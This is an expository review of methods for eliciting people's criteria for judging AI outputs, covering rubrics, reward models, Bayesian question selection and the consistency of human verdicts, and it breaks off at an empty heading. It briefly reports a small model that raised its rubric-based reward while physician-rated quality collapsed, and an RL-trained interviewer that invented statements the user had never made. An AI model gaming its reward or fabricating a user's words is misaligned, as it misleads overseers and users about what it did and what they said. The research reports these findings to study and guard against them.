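# Eliciting human criteria for judging AI outputs through interactive questioning

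## What an interview about judging criteria tries to recover

An elicitation interview is a sequence of questions meant to bring out the criteria by which a person judges something. Each question can depend on earlier answers. Here the person judges the outputs of AI systems, and the interviewer is usually a language model. A criterion is any feature of an output that makes the person judge it better or worse, such as accuracy or brevity. Few people who judge AI outputs have written down their criteria. Developers want a written list, called a rubric, because it can guide the evaluation and training of AI systems on a scale that no human judge could manage.

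Suppose a hospital pharmacist judges AI summaries of drug trials written for patients. Given two summaries of the same trial, she can usually pick the better one in a minute or two. When asked how, she says she wants accuracy, plain language and brevity. She hasn't said how much plain language she would give up for a fuller account of the side effects, whether one wrong figure loses a summary a few marks or rules it out, or whether brevity played any part in her last ten choices.

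### How a verdict reaches an AI system

The best-known way to train an AI system on her verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically as pairwise comparisons (the pharmacist sees two summaries and picks one), and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Nobody asks the pharmacist for a rule, so her criteria enter the reward model only through her choices and remain implicit in its parameters.

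Reward models also need many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting. One alternative is a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs, with or without a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria in natural language that an evaluator can check one by one and another evaluator can check with the same result.

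Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of this kind in training. For each medical or scientific question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 rubric items, and a judge model assessed answers against them to produce the reward. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written scoring rubrics, their best version beat training on a judge model's 1-to-10 rating alone by up to 31% in relative terms. Their rubrics came from reference answers rather than interviews. In one comparison, rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as human-written ones (35.9% against 34.8% overall), while rubrics it wrote without one did worse (32.0%). No reference answer exists for what this pharmacist wants her patients to read, so an interviewer has to ask her.

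Asking people for their criteria seems to take little time. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview each participant for only five minutes. They call this kind of questioning generative active task elicitation. The resulting rubric is also readable, so the pharmacist's head of department can object to item four, which nobody can do with a reward model. Answers also include reasons. The pharmacist's click on summary A records only that she preferred it, but her comment that "B never mentions the liver warning" shows a developer what to fix.

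In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Using the instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 71% of their choices in 13 new pairs. Using the 13 earlier choices instead, it predicted 74%, and two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. Most of the shortfall seems to come from how people wrote the instructions, because when an AI system wrote them from the subjects' position, they worked about as well as the choices did. That is mildly encouraging for interviews, since an interviewer's questions are meant to draw out what people omit when they write alone. But lotteries are a limited test, because they differ in only a handful of numbers, while two summaries of a trial can differ in ways that nobody has thought to list.

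Interviewing people about their judgement is much older than language models. Decision analysts question a decision-maker about trade-offs between objectives and build a scoring formula from the answers. Market researchers use a related method, conjoint analysis, to infer the formula's weights from people's reactions to whole product descriptions. Software engineers use requirements elicitation to find out what users need when the users cannot fully foresee or express it. Psychologists have people think aloud during a task and analyse the transcript. Li and colleagues place their work in this line. Judgement analysis, a neighbouring tradition, estimates from many verdicts how much weight a judge gives each feature and compares the result with the weights the judge reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies that comparison to ratings of AI responses.

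### A simple model of judgement

The simplest model of what the pharmacist does treats the value of a summary as a weighted sum:

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i \, c_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is a summary, $c_i(x)$ is its score on criterion $i$ (say from 0 to 1), and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that criterion. Her choices will not be perfectly regular, so the model deals in probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

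When the two values are equal, she picks each summary half the time, and the further A's value exceeds the other's, the more likely she is to pick A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the usual training objective for reward models uses the same formula. A reward model gives $V$ as a single number, which the interview is meant to break down into the criteria behind it.

Suppose summary A is complete but long and a little technical. Summary B fits on one page and reads easily, but it omits a rare and serious liver reaction. With invented weights and scores:

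| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plain language | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Brevity | 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Value V** | | **6.8** | **8.0** |

B leads by 1.2, so the model predicts that she will pick B about 77% of the time. If all the weights were half as large, accuracy would still count for two and a half times as much as brevity, but the lead would shrink to 0.6 and she would pick B only 65% of the time. Weights estimated from choices therefore mix up how much a criterion matters with how consistently the person applies it.

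The formula uses only the differences between the two summaries, which limits what we can learn from her verdicts. If every summary she has compared gave the right dose, her verdicts contain no information about how much a wrong dose would matter to her, but an interviewer can ask her directly.

She might well refuse B outright, however easily it reads. A veto rule captures this:

$$V^{*}(x) = g(x) \sum_i w_i \, c_i(x)$$

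where $g(x)$ is 0 if the summary fails any critical criterion and 1 otherwise. If the missing liver reaction counts as such a failure, B drops to 0 and she picks A practically every time. A very heavy weight on accuracy would not do the same job. If its weight went from 5 to 50, B would lose, but then a trivial rounding difference worth 0.1 on accuracy would cost 5 points, as much as plain language and brevity can earn between them. A veto has a threshold. Below it nothing else counts, and above it she goes back to ordinary trade-offs.

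Published rubrics differ on whether an output can make up for a serious failure. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response. But their weighted-sum version gives essential items a weight of 1.0 and "important" items 0.7, so two important items more than make up for a missing essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if an output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a single confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else.

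*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests how much the rule for combining criteria can matter. In its experiments, a small language model (4 billion parameters) was trained on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, the kind used in the reward, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not get lost in the text. Bundling the same criteria, word for word, so that a bundle counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The rule does not explain all of the loss, since even the paper's full method,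 which adds a failure clause to each bundle, reached only 36.8. Language models rather than clinicians did the scoring.

So the interviewer has to recover the list of criteria, their weights and the rule that combines them. The list is the easiest of these to recover. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 mostly technical volunteers which criteria they use to judge AI outputs, and 92% picked correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own workflow. The pharmacist's answer would look much like theirs. But the paper points out that people with similar criteria in mind can interpret or weight them differently, and so prefer different outputs.

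Weights are harder to get by asking, because people call nearly everything important. The 1,396 participants whose ratings Chen and colleagues analysed gave helpfulness, factuality and fluency average importance scores of 90, 89 and 87 out of 100. An interviewer can learn almost nothing from these scores about how much of one quality people would give up for another. The answer "accuracy, plain language and brevity" also doesn't include a rule for combining these criteria. To find the rule, the interviewer has to ask her about a specific case, such as whether a well-written one-page summary with the wrong dose would ever be acceptable.

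### Three standards of success

Stated criteria are the ones a person gives when asked how they judge. Inferred criteria are an analyst's estimate of the criteria that best explain the person's actual judgements. Endorsed criteria are the ones the person would stand by after reflection, whether or not they judge by them now.

An interview directly yields stated criteria, and whether it has succeeded depends on what they are for. They might be meant to predict the person's held-out judgements, which are kept out of the interview and used only to test its result. They might be meant to name the features that drive the person's judgements, so that changing only a named feature would change the verdict. Or they might be meant to state what the person would endorse.

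An interview with the pharmacist can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the careful summaries in her pile tend to be both correct and neatly laid out, and she judges mostly by layout because she has no time to check each figure against the trial report. Asked for her criterion, she says "accuracy". A rubric based on accuracy predicts her verdicts well, and she would endorse it, but it misidentifies their cause. The mistake stays hidden until a language model produces neat summaries with wrong numbers. She approves those summaries, and the rubric no longer predicts her verdicts.

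She might also sincerely favor brevity, knowing that patients stop reading after a page, yet repeatedly pick the longer summary because it feels more thorough. She endorses this criterion, but it neither predicts nor explains her choices. Or she might admit, accurately, that she likes a reassuring tone. That preference predicts her choices, but after thinking about patients who ignore warning signs, she would not want any system trained on it.

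Chen and colleagues found that, among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association of the twelve text features they measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher. The survey in which participants had stated their priorities covered neither length nor layout. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. The reasons they gave for a choice closely matched how well they thought the answer did on the quality they named, but had little relation to the measured text features. So a person who says "I picked it because it was more accurate" may be reporting a real impression of accuracy that length or layout helped to create. The study is observational and used crude text measures for qualities such as factuality,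 so it cannot establish that length itself caused the higher ratings.

Endorsement is the hardest of these to test, because no number of verdicts can show whether a person endorses a criterion. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) draws on work in economics and marketing in which stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. If that holds for judging criteria, stated criteria may be closer to endorsed ones than to inferred ones. Stated and endorsed criteria can still differ, since the pharmacist might say what she thinks a good pharmacist would say, then reject it after thinking it over honestly.

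A service that only has to guess which summary she would pick can work with a wrong explanation of her choices, as long as its predictions are accurate. A hospital that wants a judge model to screen summaries in her place needs more than accurate predictions, because the model would be carrying out oversight, the human checking and correction of AI systems, on her behalf. If its rubric reproduced her bias toward longer summaries, that bias would affect every summary the hospital sends out.

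Whichever standard applies, the procedure depends on two assumptions about her. The first is that her judgements are consistent enough to describe. If she picks A on Monday and B on Thursday for no discernible reason, no set of weights will capture her choices, and if her criteria change as she works through the pile (criteria drift), an interview records only the criteria she held at the time. The second is that she can report what drives her judgements. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu. The rule may have been wrong from the start or merely incomplete, but a system that followed it would have rejected an address the participant accepted.

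The standards depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Prediction requires consistency, but it does not require self-knowledge if the interviewer also collects verdicts on examples. Identifying what drives the pharmacist's judgments from her answers alone requires both consistency and self-knowledge. Endorsement strictly requires neither, because she can sincerely stand by brevity even if she judges erratically and misdescribes how she judges.

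## How the interviewer chooses its questions

The pharmacist has perhaps ten minutes for an interview. The interviewer can ask what she values, show her pairs of summaries, or ask her about hard cases, and use each answer to choose the next question. The simplest way to choose questions is to tell a language model to ask whatever will reveal the most about her criteria. The alternative is to calculate how much each possible question should reveal, which requires an explicit assumption about how she answers.

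### Leaving the choice to a language model

Generative active task elicitation (GATE), the method of Li and colleagues, treats elicitation as a trade-off between the person's effort and the accuracy of the result. Let $f$ stand for the decisions the person would really make, $s$ for the record that the elicitation produces (a transcript, say), and $\hat{f}(s)$ for the decisions that a model predicts from that record. The aim is to minimise, on average over people,

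$$\alpha \, C(s) + \beta \, A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

$C(s)$ is the effort, which could be the number of words typed. $A$ is the average disagreement between the predicted and the real decisions. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort a given gain in agreement is worth. A hospital that plans to screen thousands of summaries with the pharmacist's rubric should set $\beta$ high and question her for longer.

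Li and colleagues fixed the effort at five minutes and compared how well different methods predicted people's decisions, rather than optimising this formula directly. At each turn, they gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the transcript so far, and told it to write the most informative next question, keep it short and ask about something new. The system did not measure how informative each question was.

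The interviewing model asked three kinds of question. In the first, the model invents an example and the person labels it. For instance, it asked whether a form should accept the email address user.name@123-example.com. Such examples can show people cases they might never have considered, but the label alone doesn't show which feature of the case decided it. The second kind is a yes/no question about a general rule, which is easy to answer but limited to rules the model thinks of. The third kind is an open-ended question, which can bring up criteria the model hadn't thought of but may be too broad to answer well.

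The experiment had 388 participants, between 19 and 31 for each method in each domain. Some said which online articles they would read, some judged when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and others decided which strings count as valid email addresses. After the five minutes, participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the record to estimate the probability that each person would say yes. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much the record raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. They reported this gain at the end of the interview and as a time-weighted score, which is higher for methods that get useful answers early.

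For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. GATE's questions scored higher than these descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score, though the differences were often not statistically significant. Yes/no questions did better than the descriptions in every setting. For articles, two further groups labelled existing examples, and open-ended questions did significantly better than both. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

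Email validation gave the weakest results. Only the generated examples significantly improved on asking nothing, and the written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than no information. One participant who wrote a description gave a rule about .com and co.uk that contradicted their later verdict on a .edu address. People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. This is probably the study's best argument for an interviewer, since someone who believes a description is complete has no reason to add to it.

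Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had shifted people's later answers. For each test case, they compared the share of yes answers among people GPT-4 had questioned with the share among people who had only written a description, and saw no effect. But the check compares averages across different people, so opposite shifts would cancel out. It also wouldn't detect a shift that five minutes of writing and five minutes of questions cause equally.

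People did not judge AI outputs in any of the three domains. An email address is either valid or invalid, and whether to read an article depends mostly on its topic. The pharmacist has to weigh several qualities of a long text, some of which take effort to check. The study therefore shows that a language model can ask useful questions about preferences, but not how well this works for the criteria behind judgements like hers. It also used a GPT-4 model from mid-2023, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would choose its questions.

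### What an answer is worth

Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, gives "most informative" an exact meaning. The interviewer starts with probabilities over the possible states of whatever it wants to know, here called $\theta$. Entropy, written $H$ and measured in bits, describes how uncertain these probabilities are. Even odds between two possibilities amount to 1 bit, and certainty to 0. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the amount by which its answer $y$ should reduce the entropy on average:

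$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid q, y)\big]$$

To evaluate a question, the interviewer needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible $\theta$. It then works out how its probabilities for $\theta$ would change after each answer and averages the remaining uncertainty, weighting each answer by its probability.

Suppose the pharmacist puts either accuracy or brevity first, and the interviewer assigns each a probability of 0.5. The interviewer can ask, "Do you like short summaries?" She will say yes with probability 0.9 if she puts brevity first. The probability is still 0.5 if she puts accuracy first, because most people like short texts when all else is equal. The interviewer can instead show her a long, accurate summary and a short one with a wrong figure, and ask which is better. Suppose she picks the summary that fits her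 first criterion 90% of the time.

| | "Do you like short summaries?" | Long and accurate, or short and faulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pro-brevity answer if brevity leads | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a pro-brevity answer if accuracy leads | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability that brevity leads after a pro-brevity answer | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Probability that brevity leads after the opposite answer | 0.17 | 0.10 |
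| Expected information gain | 0.15 bits | 0.53 bits |

The direct question has a 70% chance of getting a yes, but a yes would barely change the interviewer's odds. A no would change them much more, but there is only a 30% chance of getting one. The comparison yields over three times as much information because it makes the respondent give up one quality for the other.

### When the assumed answers are wrong

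These figures all depend on the answer model. Suppose the pharmacist puts accuracy first but has no time to check the summary's numbers against the trial report. She often misses the fault, so she picks the short summary 70% of the time. The interviewer's answer model still sets that probability at only 10% for a judge who puts accuracy first.

Over ten such pairs, she picks the short summary seven times and the long one three times. Each short pick multiplies the interviewer's odds for brevity by nine, and each long pick divides them by nine. She made four more short picks than long ones, so the odds reach 6,561 to 1 that she puts brevity first, which is false. Ten more pairs with the same split would bring the odds to about 43 million to 1. With a correct answer model, the first ten choices would have given a probability of about 82% that she puts accuracy first, because someone who put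 brevity first would have picked the short summary about nine times out of ten.

The wrong model also leads the interviewer to choose the wrong question. Given how often she misses the fault, the comparison yields only about 0.05 bits, less than the direct question, even though the model rated the comparison much higher. The calculation can't reveal this error because it only compares the possibilities on the interviewer's list with one another. If she judges by layout but the list includes only accuracy and brevity, the interviewer will still become confident in one of them if it happens to correlate with layout in the examples.

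One remedy is to put attention into the answer model. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this for robots that learn how people want them to carry objects. In the notation used for the pharmacist, their model becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i b_i w_i (c_i(A) - c_i(B))}}$$

where $b_i$ is how much attention she gives to criterion $i$ in this comparison. If she doesn't check the figures at all, $b_i$ for accuracy is 0, and her choice contains no information about how much accuracy matters to her.

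Their robot first watches a person demonstrate the task and works out which features the demonstrations left unclear, such as the distance to keep from bystanders. It then tells the person to focus on those features and asks them to choose between movements that differ on them. An interviewer could ask the pharmacist to check the figures before she chooses, though her answer would then describe how she judges when told to check.

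Merker and colleagues also show that if the robot starts by relying on everything it inferred from the demonstrations, it uses its early questions to correct its own errors. They had it keep its estimates for the features that people had demonstrated well, treat the unclear ones as unknown and assume that irrelevant ones hardly matter. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, this starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. An interviewer that treated the pharmacist's opening answer, "accuracy, plain language and brevity", as settled could waste questions in the same way.

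### Pairing a language model with a probability model

Classical methods for choosing questions need someone to write a fixed list of features first. A language model can write such a list for almost any domain, but it is poor at tracking probabilities over a conversation. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with classical methods in a system called OPEN.

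GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to the person, ranked by likely importance. The system then sets up a probability distribution over the weights, which are how much each feature matters to the person, with more spread for features near the top of the ranking. It searches all comparisons between two options, each with two of the ten features, for the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example for each option. The system represents the distribution as a set of imaginary people, each with definite weights. After the real person answers, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how likely each imaginary person was to give the same answer. It gives more influence to those who were more likely to, then draws a new set around them.

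Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news articles. Each condition had about 40 people, five minutes of questions and a test on 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's probability model predicted people's choices better from their answers to OPEN's questions than from their answers to comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. It also predicted better than GPT-4 did when both used OPEN's questions. Results were significantly worse when people had to interpret the feature lists without GPT-4's wording, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Participants' own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly, so the system had to learn the weights from comparisons.

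With GPT-4 as the predictor, the simpler approach of asking open-ended questions did far better than pairwise comparisons, including those OPEN had selected. OPEN did best overall, but only with its own predictor, which could not use free text. Some people complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive. Ideally, an interviewer would accept free-text answers and still keep track of what it has learned, but OPEN could not do both.

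*APRICOT* (2024), a system for household robots, writes several candidate descriptions of what the user wants and has a language model propose questions that would distinguish between them. It estimates how a user who fits each description would answer by having a language model play that user. This allows the questions to be about anything, but any errors in the model's portrayal of the user carry over into the calculation used to choose questions.

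An interviewer can also use other users' preferences to choose its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that asks users how they want an AI system to answer, for example with analogies or formal definitions. CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from the complete preference profiles of many simulated users, so it can infer from a new user's dislike of conversational tone that they probably want formal definitions. It can pick the question with the most uncertain answer or the one whose answer is most informative about the user's other preferences. These can be different questions, because a person's taste in humour may be hard to guess but no help in predicting their other preferences.

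A typical user cared about two to four of 15 criteria, and CAPE could ask about up to five. Bose and colleagues scored the final responses on a scale where 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is one written with the full profile. CAPE scored 77 to 87 across four sets of problems. A small language model (8 billion parameters) told only to ask good questions scored 18 to 31, and another copy trained by reinforcement learning to interview scored 55 to 76. On the maths problems, the trained copy asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

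But a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences reached 72 to 82, so CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Little of that gain came from choosing the questions well. With the same learned correlations, the system closed 21% of the remaining gap using random questions and 24% using chosen ones, so choosing them saved the equivalent of one question per user. For the pharmacist, this suggests that knowing how other pharmacists judge summaries could help more than an ideal sequence of questions. However, collecting such profiles would take many interviews, and the rubric would contain items she had never confirmed. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct what the system infers.

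### Asking only when the answer matters

Information gain treats every bit as equally useful. If the interviewer is already 98% sure that the pharmacist would reject any summary with a wrong dose, asking her about it can yield at most 0.14 bits. A question about her taste in headings could easily yield more, but the hospital would care far more about the 2% chance that the interviewer is wrong about her dose criterion.

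Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore choose questions by how much the answer should improve what the system does next. In its simplest form, the net value of a question is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid q, y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)] - \mathrm{cost}(q)$$

where $a$ is an action, such as adopting a particular rubric, and $U$ is how good that action turns out to be. The first term is what the system can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, and the second is what it can expect if it acts now.

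The difference shows up in the pharmacist's case. The hospital has to adopt a rubric that puts either accuracy or brevity first, and faulty summaries are much worse than long ones. With invented values:

| | She puts accuracy first | She puts brevity first |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the accuracy-first rubric | 10 | 9 |
| Adopt the brevity-first rubric | 0 | 10 |

At even odds, the accuracy-first rubric has an expected value of 9.5 and the brevity-first rubric 5. The interviewer now asks her to choose between the long, accurate summary and the short, faulty one. Her answer should provide 0.53 bits of information on average if the original answer model holds. If she picks the long one, the hospital keeps the accuracy-first rubric. If she picks the short one, the probability that she puts brevity first rises to 90%, but the accuracy-first rubric still has the higher expected value, 9.1 against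 9.0. Neither answer changes the hospital's decision, so the question takes a minute of her time without improving the choice of rubric.

But a second comparison could change it. If she picks a short, faulty summary twice, the brevity-first rubric becomes clearly better, and the two questions together are worth about 0.36 points before costs. A rule that evaluates only one question ahead would stop before asking the first. REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has this limit because a full plan over possible conversations would take too much computation. OPEN and CAPE also calculate information gain one question at a time, but under that measure the first comparison has value because it narrows the possibilities.

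REVOIR also takes into account that users may correct the system after it acts. If corrections take little effort, it often makes sense to show the pharmacist a draft rubric and let her object. On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. General reasoning models were worse at deciding when to ask, and mostly asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

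The approach can only be used when the purpose of the answers is known. A developer who will use the rubric only to screen one kind of summary can estimate, at least roughly, the value of each outcome. If the rubric may later guide the training of a new model, nobody can list the outputs it will have to score. Information gain may then be the more sensible target, even though it doesn't account for the stakes.

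### Simulated respondents and real ones

CAPE's and REVOIR's results come from simulated users. Researchers write down a set of preferences, instruct a language model to answer as someone who has them, and then score the system against the same preferences. Because such a user has definite preferences before the interview starts and can report them when asked, the setup guarantees the assumptions that the pharmacist is consistent and knows how she judges. Either assumption can fail in a real interview. In the ratings Chen and colleagues analysed, real participants' stated priorities revealed little about the concrete features they rewarded. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences of real users.

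REVOIR's tests are slightly harder than this because the system's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it talks to, so its answer model is unlikely to match the answers perfectly. But the simulated user still has a fixed intention and can state it.

Simulated users can also accept an interviewer's mistakes. When Bose and colleagues let their simulated users elaborate on answers, the interviewer trained by reinforcement learning learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated users accepted them. A real pharmacist would presumably object if an interviewer made up an opinion for her. The researchers switched to simulated users that answer briefly and volunteer nothing.

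Li and colleagues reran their experiments with GPT-4 playing people with different interests or moral views, to check whether the same methods did better as with real respondents. The simulations roughly matched the human results for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. Judging a summary for patients seems closer to moral reasoning than to setting a rule for email addresses, because it can depend on how much harm an omission might do.

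*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real people and recent AI outputs. The researchers recruited 960 people to compare either texts about food written by GPT-4o or images made by GPT-Image-1. For each request, their system, UserAlign, had to find the person's favorite in a pool of 20 texts or 40 images.

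UserAlign chooses comparisons by a different rule from information gain. The first option is the output ranked highest by its current estimate of the person's preferences. The second is the output that could beat the first by the largest margin under any set of weights that fits the answers so far. UserAlign treats each answer as free of error, so a single choice rules out every set of weights that disagrees with it. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but one mistaken answer rules out the person's true weights. If people answered against their own preferences 10% of the time, about two-thirds of ten-question sessions would contain at least one such answer.

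Half the participants role-played a person from a short description, and the rest chose by their own preferences. At the end, participants compared the system's pick with a standard response from the same AI model. The table shows how often they preferred the pick, after 10 comparisons for texts and 20 for images.

| | Random comparisons | Chosen comparisons | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
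| Texts, role-played person | 78.3% | 89.2% | 10.9 |
| Texts, own preferences | 76.7% | 85.8% | 9.1 |
| Images, role-played person | 81.5% | 90.0% | 8.5 |
| Images, own preferences | 79.2% | 82.4% | 3.2 |

Choosing the comparisons helped in every row, but it helped less when people followed their own preferences. Each percentage comes from about 120 sessions, so the standard error of each difference is roughly 5 points, and the 9.1-point gain for people's own preferences is a little under two standard errors. The role-players are a middle case, because they are real people following preferences that someone else wrote. We would expect the benefit to shrink without the script if testing on simulated users makes these methods look better than they are, but the study is too small to establish this.

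As with CAPE, most of the benefit came from asking any questions at all, even randomly chosen ones. A text picked at random from the pool beat the standard response only about 44% of the time, and ten random comparisons raised this to 77% for people's own preferences. Pădurean and colleagues did not try to find out why people had those preferences. The system's estimate is a list of 64 or 512 numbers that a head of department could not interpret, and it applies to only one request.

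Smaller studies better show what real people say about AI outputs when asked. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at interfaces that an AI system had generated for tasks such as planning an event, and said what they would keep or change. They made 332 requests for changes and often disagreed about the same element. One wanted more detail inside a budget pie chart, another wanted a plain list, and a third had no use for the proportions. Several found it hard to imagine alternatives when the interface looked finished, and one said plain boxes would have made him feel he could still change things.

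In another study with 12 people, Kim and colleagues found that responses to the system's prompts varied more from person to person than from task to task. So an interviewer may have to learn which kind of question suits the pharmacist, as well as what she thinks of the summaries. For example, she might have much more to say about a rough draft than about a polished one. But these studies were small and exploratory, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the preferences people expressed would predict their later judgements.

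## Whether a person's judgements are consistent enough to describe

Every method of choosing questions treats the pharmacist's answers as evidence about one set of criteria. That works only if she is consistent in three ways.

A person's judgements are consistent enough to describe only if she gives the same verdict when she sees the same pair again. She fails this test if she picks summary A before lunch and summary B after it, having learned nothing new in between. Her ranking must also stay the same when the question changes. For example, it is inconsistent if she picks A when the summaries are side by side but gives B the higher mark when she rates each one alone.

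Finally, her verdicts must not run in a circle. Suppose A lists nine side effects on three pages, B lists seven on two pages, and C lists five on one page. She ignores a difference of two side effects, so she picks the shorter text each time: B over A, and C over B. A difference of four matters to her, so she picks A over C. She might give the same verdicts every week, but no set of weights can reproduce them, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

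Cycles also occur by chance. If she ranks three summaries in order but each verdict goes against that order 20% of the time, her three comparisons will form a cycle 16% of the time. If she decided each comparison by tossing a coin, they would form one 25% of the time. The interviewer can therefore learn very little from a single cycle. Only a cycle that returns when she repeats the comparisons suggests a rule like the one above.

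### How often people repeat a verdict

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their judgements of recent AI responses. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier verdicts, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%).

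This figure limits how well any account of a person's criteria can predict their verdicts. Let the settled preference be the answer the person would pick more often if asked about the pair many times, and let $q$ be the probability that a single verdict matches it. If errors on the two occasions are independent, both verdicts match with probability $q^2$ and both miss with probability $(1-q)^2$. The two verdicts agree in either case, so

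$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. Even a perfect account of someone's settled preferences would then match only 80% of their single verdicts.

The 80% ceiling assumes that every pair is equally hard, and it is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, people are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random for the other 64%. They still agree with themselves 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but a perfect account of their judgements now matches only 68% of single verdicts. The true ceiling lies between 68% and 80%.

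Participants had said whether the preferred answer was much better or only slightly better, and their strong preferences were steadier.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, which would put the highest possible ceiling anywhere from 69% to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

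The calculation also depends on how the errors arise. If participants repeated some of their first verdicts from memory, 68% overstates their consistency. If their criteria changed over the three days, they would be more consistent than that within one sitting. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 disagreements may be ties rather than reversals. If eight were ties, participants would have given the same verdict both times in 76% of the remaining 67 comparisons, and the ceiling for those would be at most 86%.

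A language model had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially because of the stored information. People may judge less consistently when the answers in a pair are more similar.

The same paper trained a model to predict the strong preferences of people it had not seen. The model was right 72.8% of the time, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. But the highest achievable accuracy can be higher than the repeat agreement, because repeat agreement is lowered by noise in two verdicts and a prediction is compared with only one. For strong preferences, that maximum could be anywhere from 74% to 85%, so the model could be between about 1 and 12 points below it.

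People seem to be more consistent when they describe AI responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The average change was 0.33 points, so the other eight ratings each moved by one point. With so few ratings, this is only a hint, but a pharmacist could similarly read two summaries the same way each time and still waver over how to weigh what she has read.

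### When the question changes the ranking

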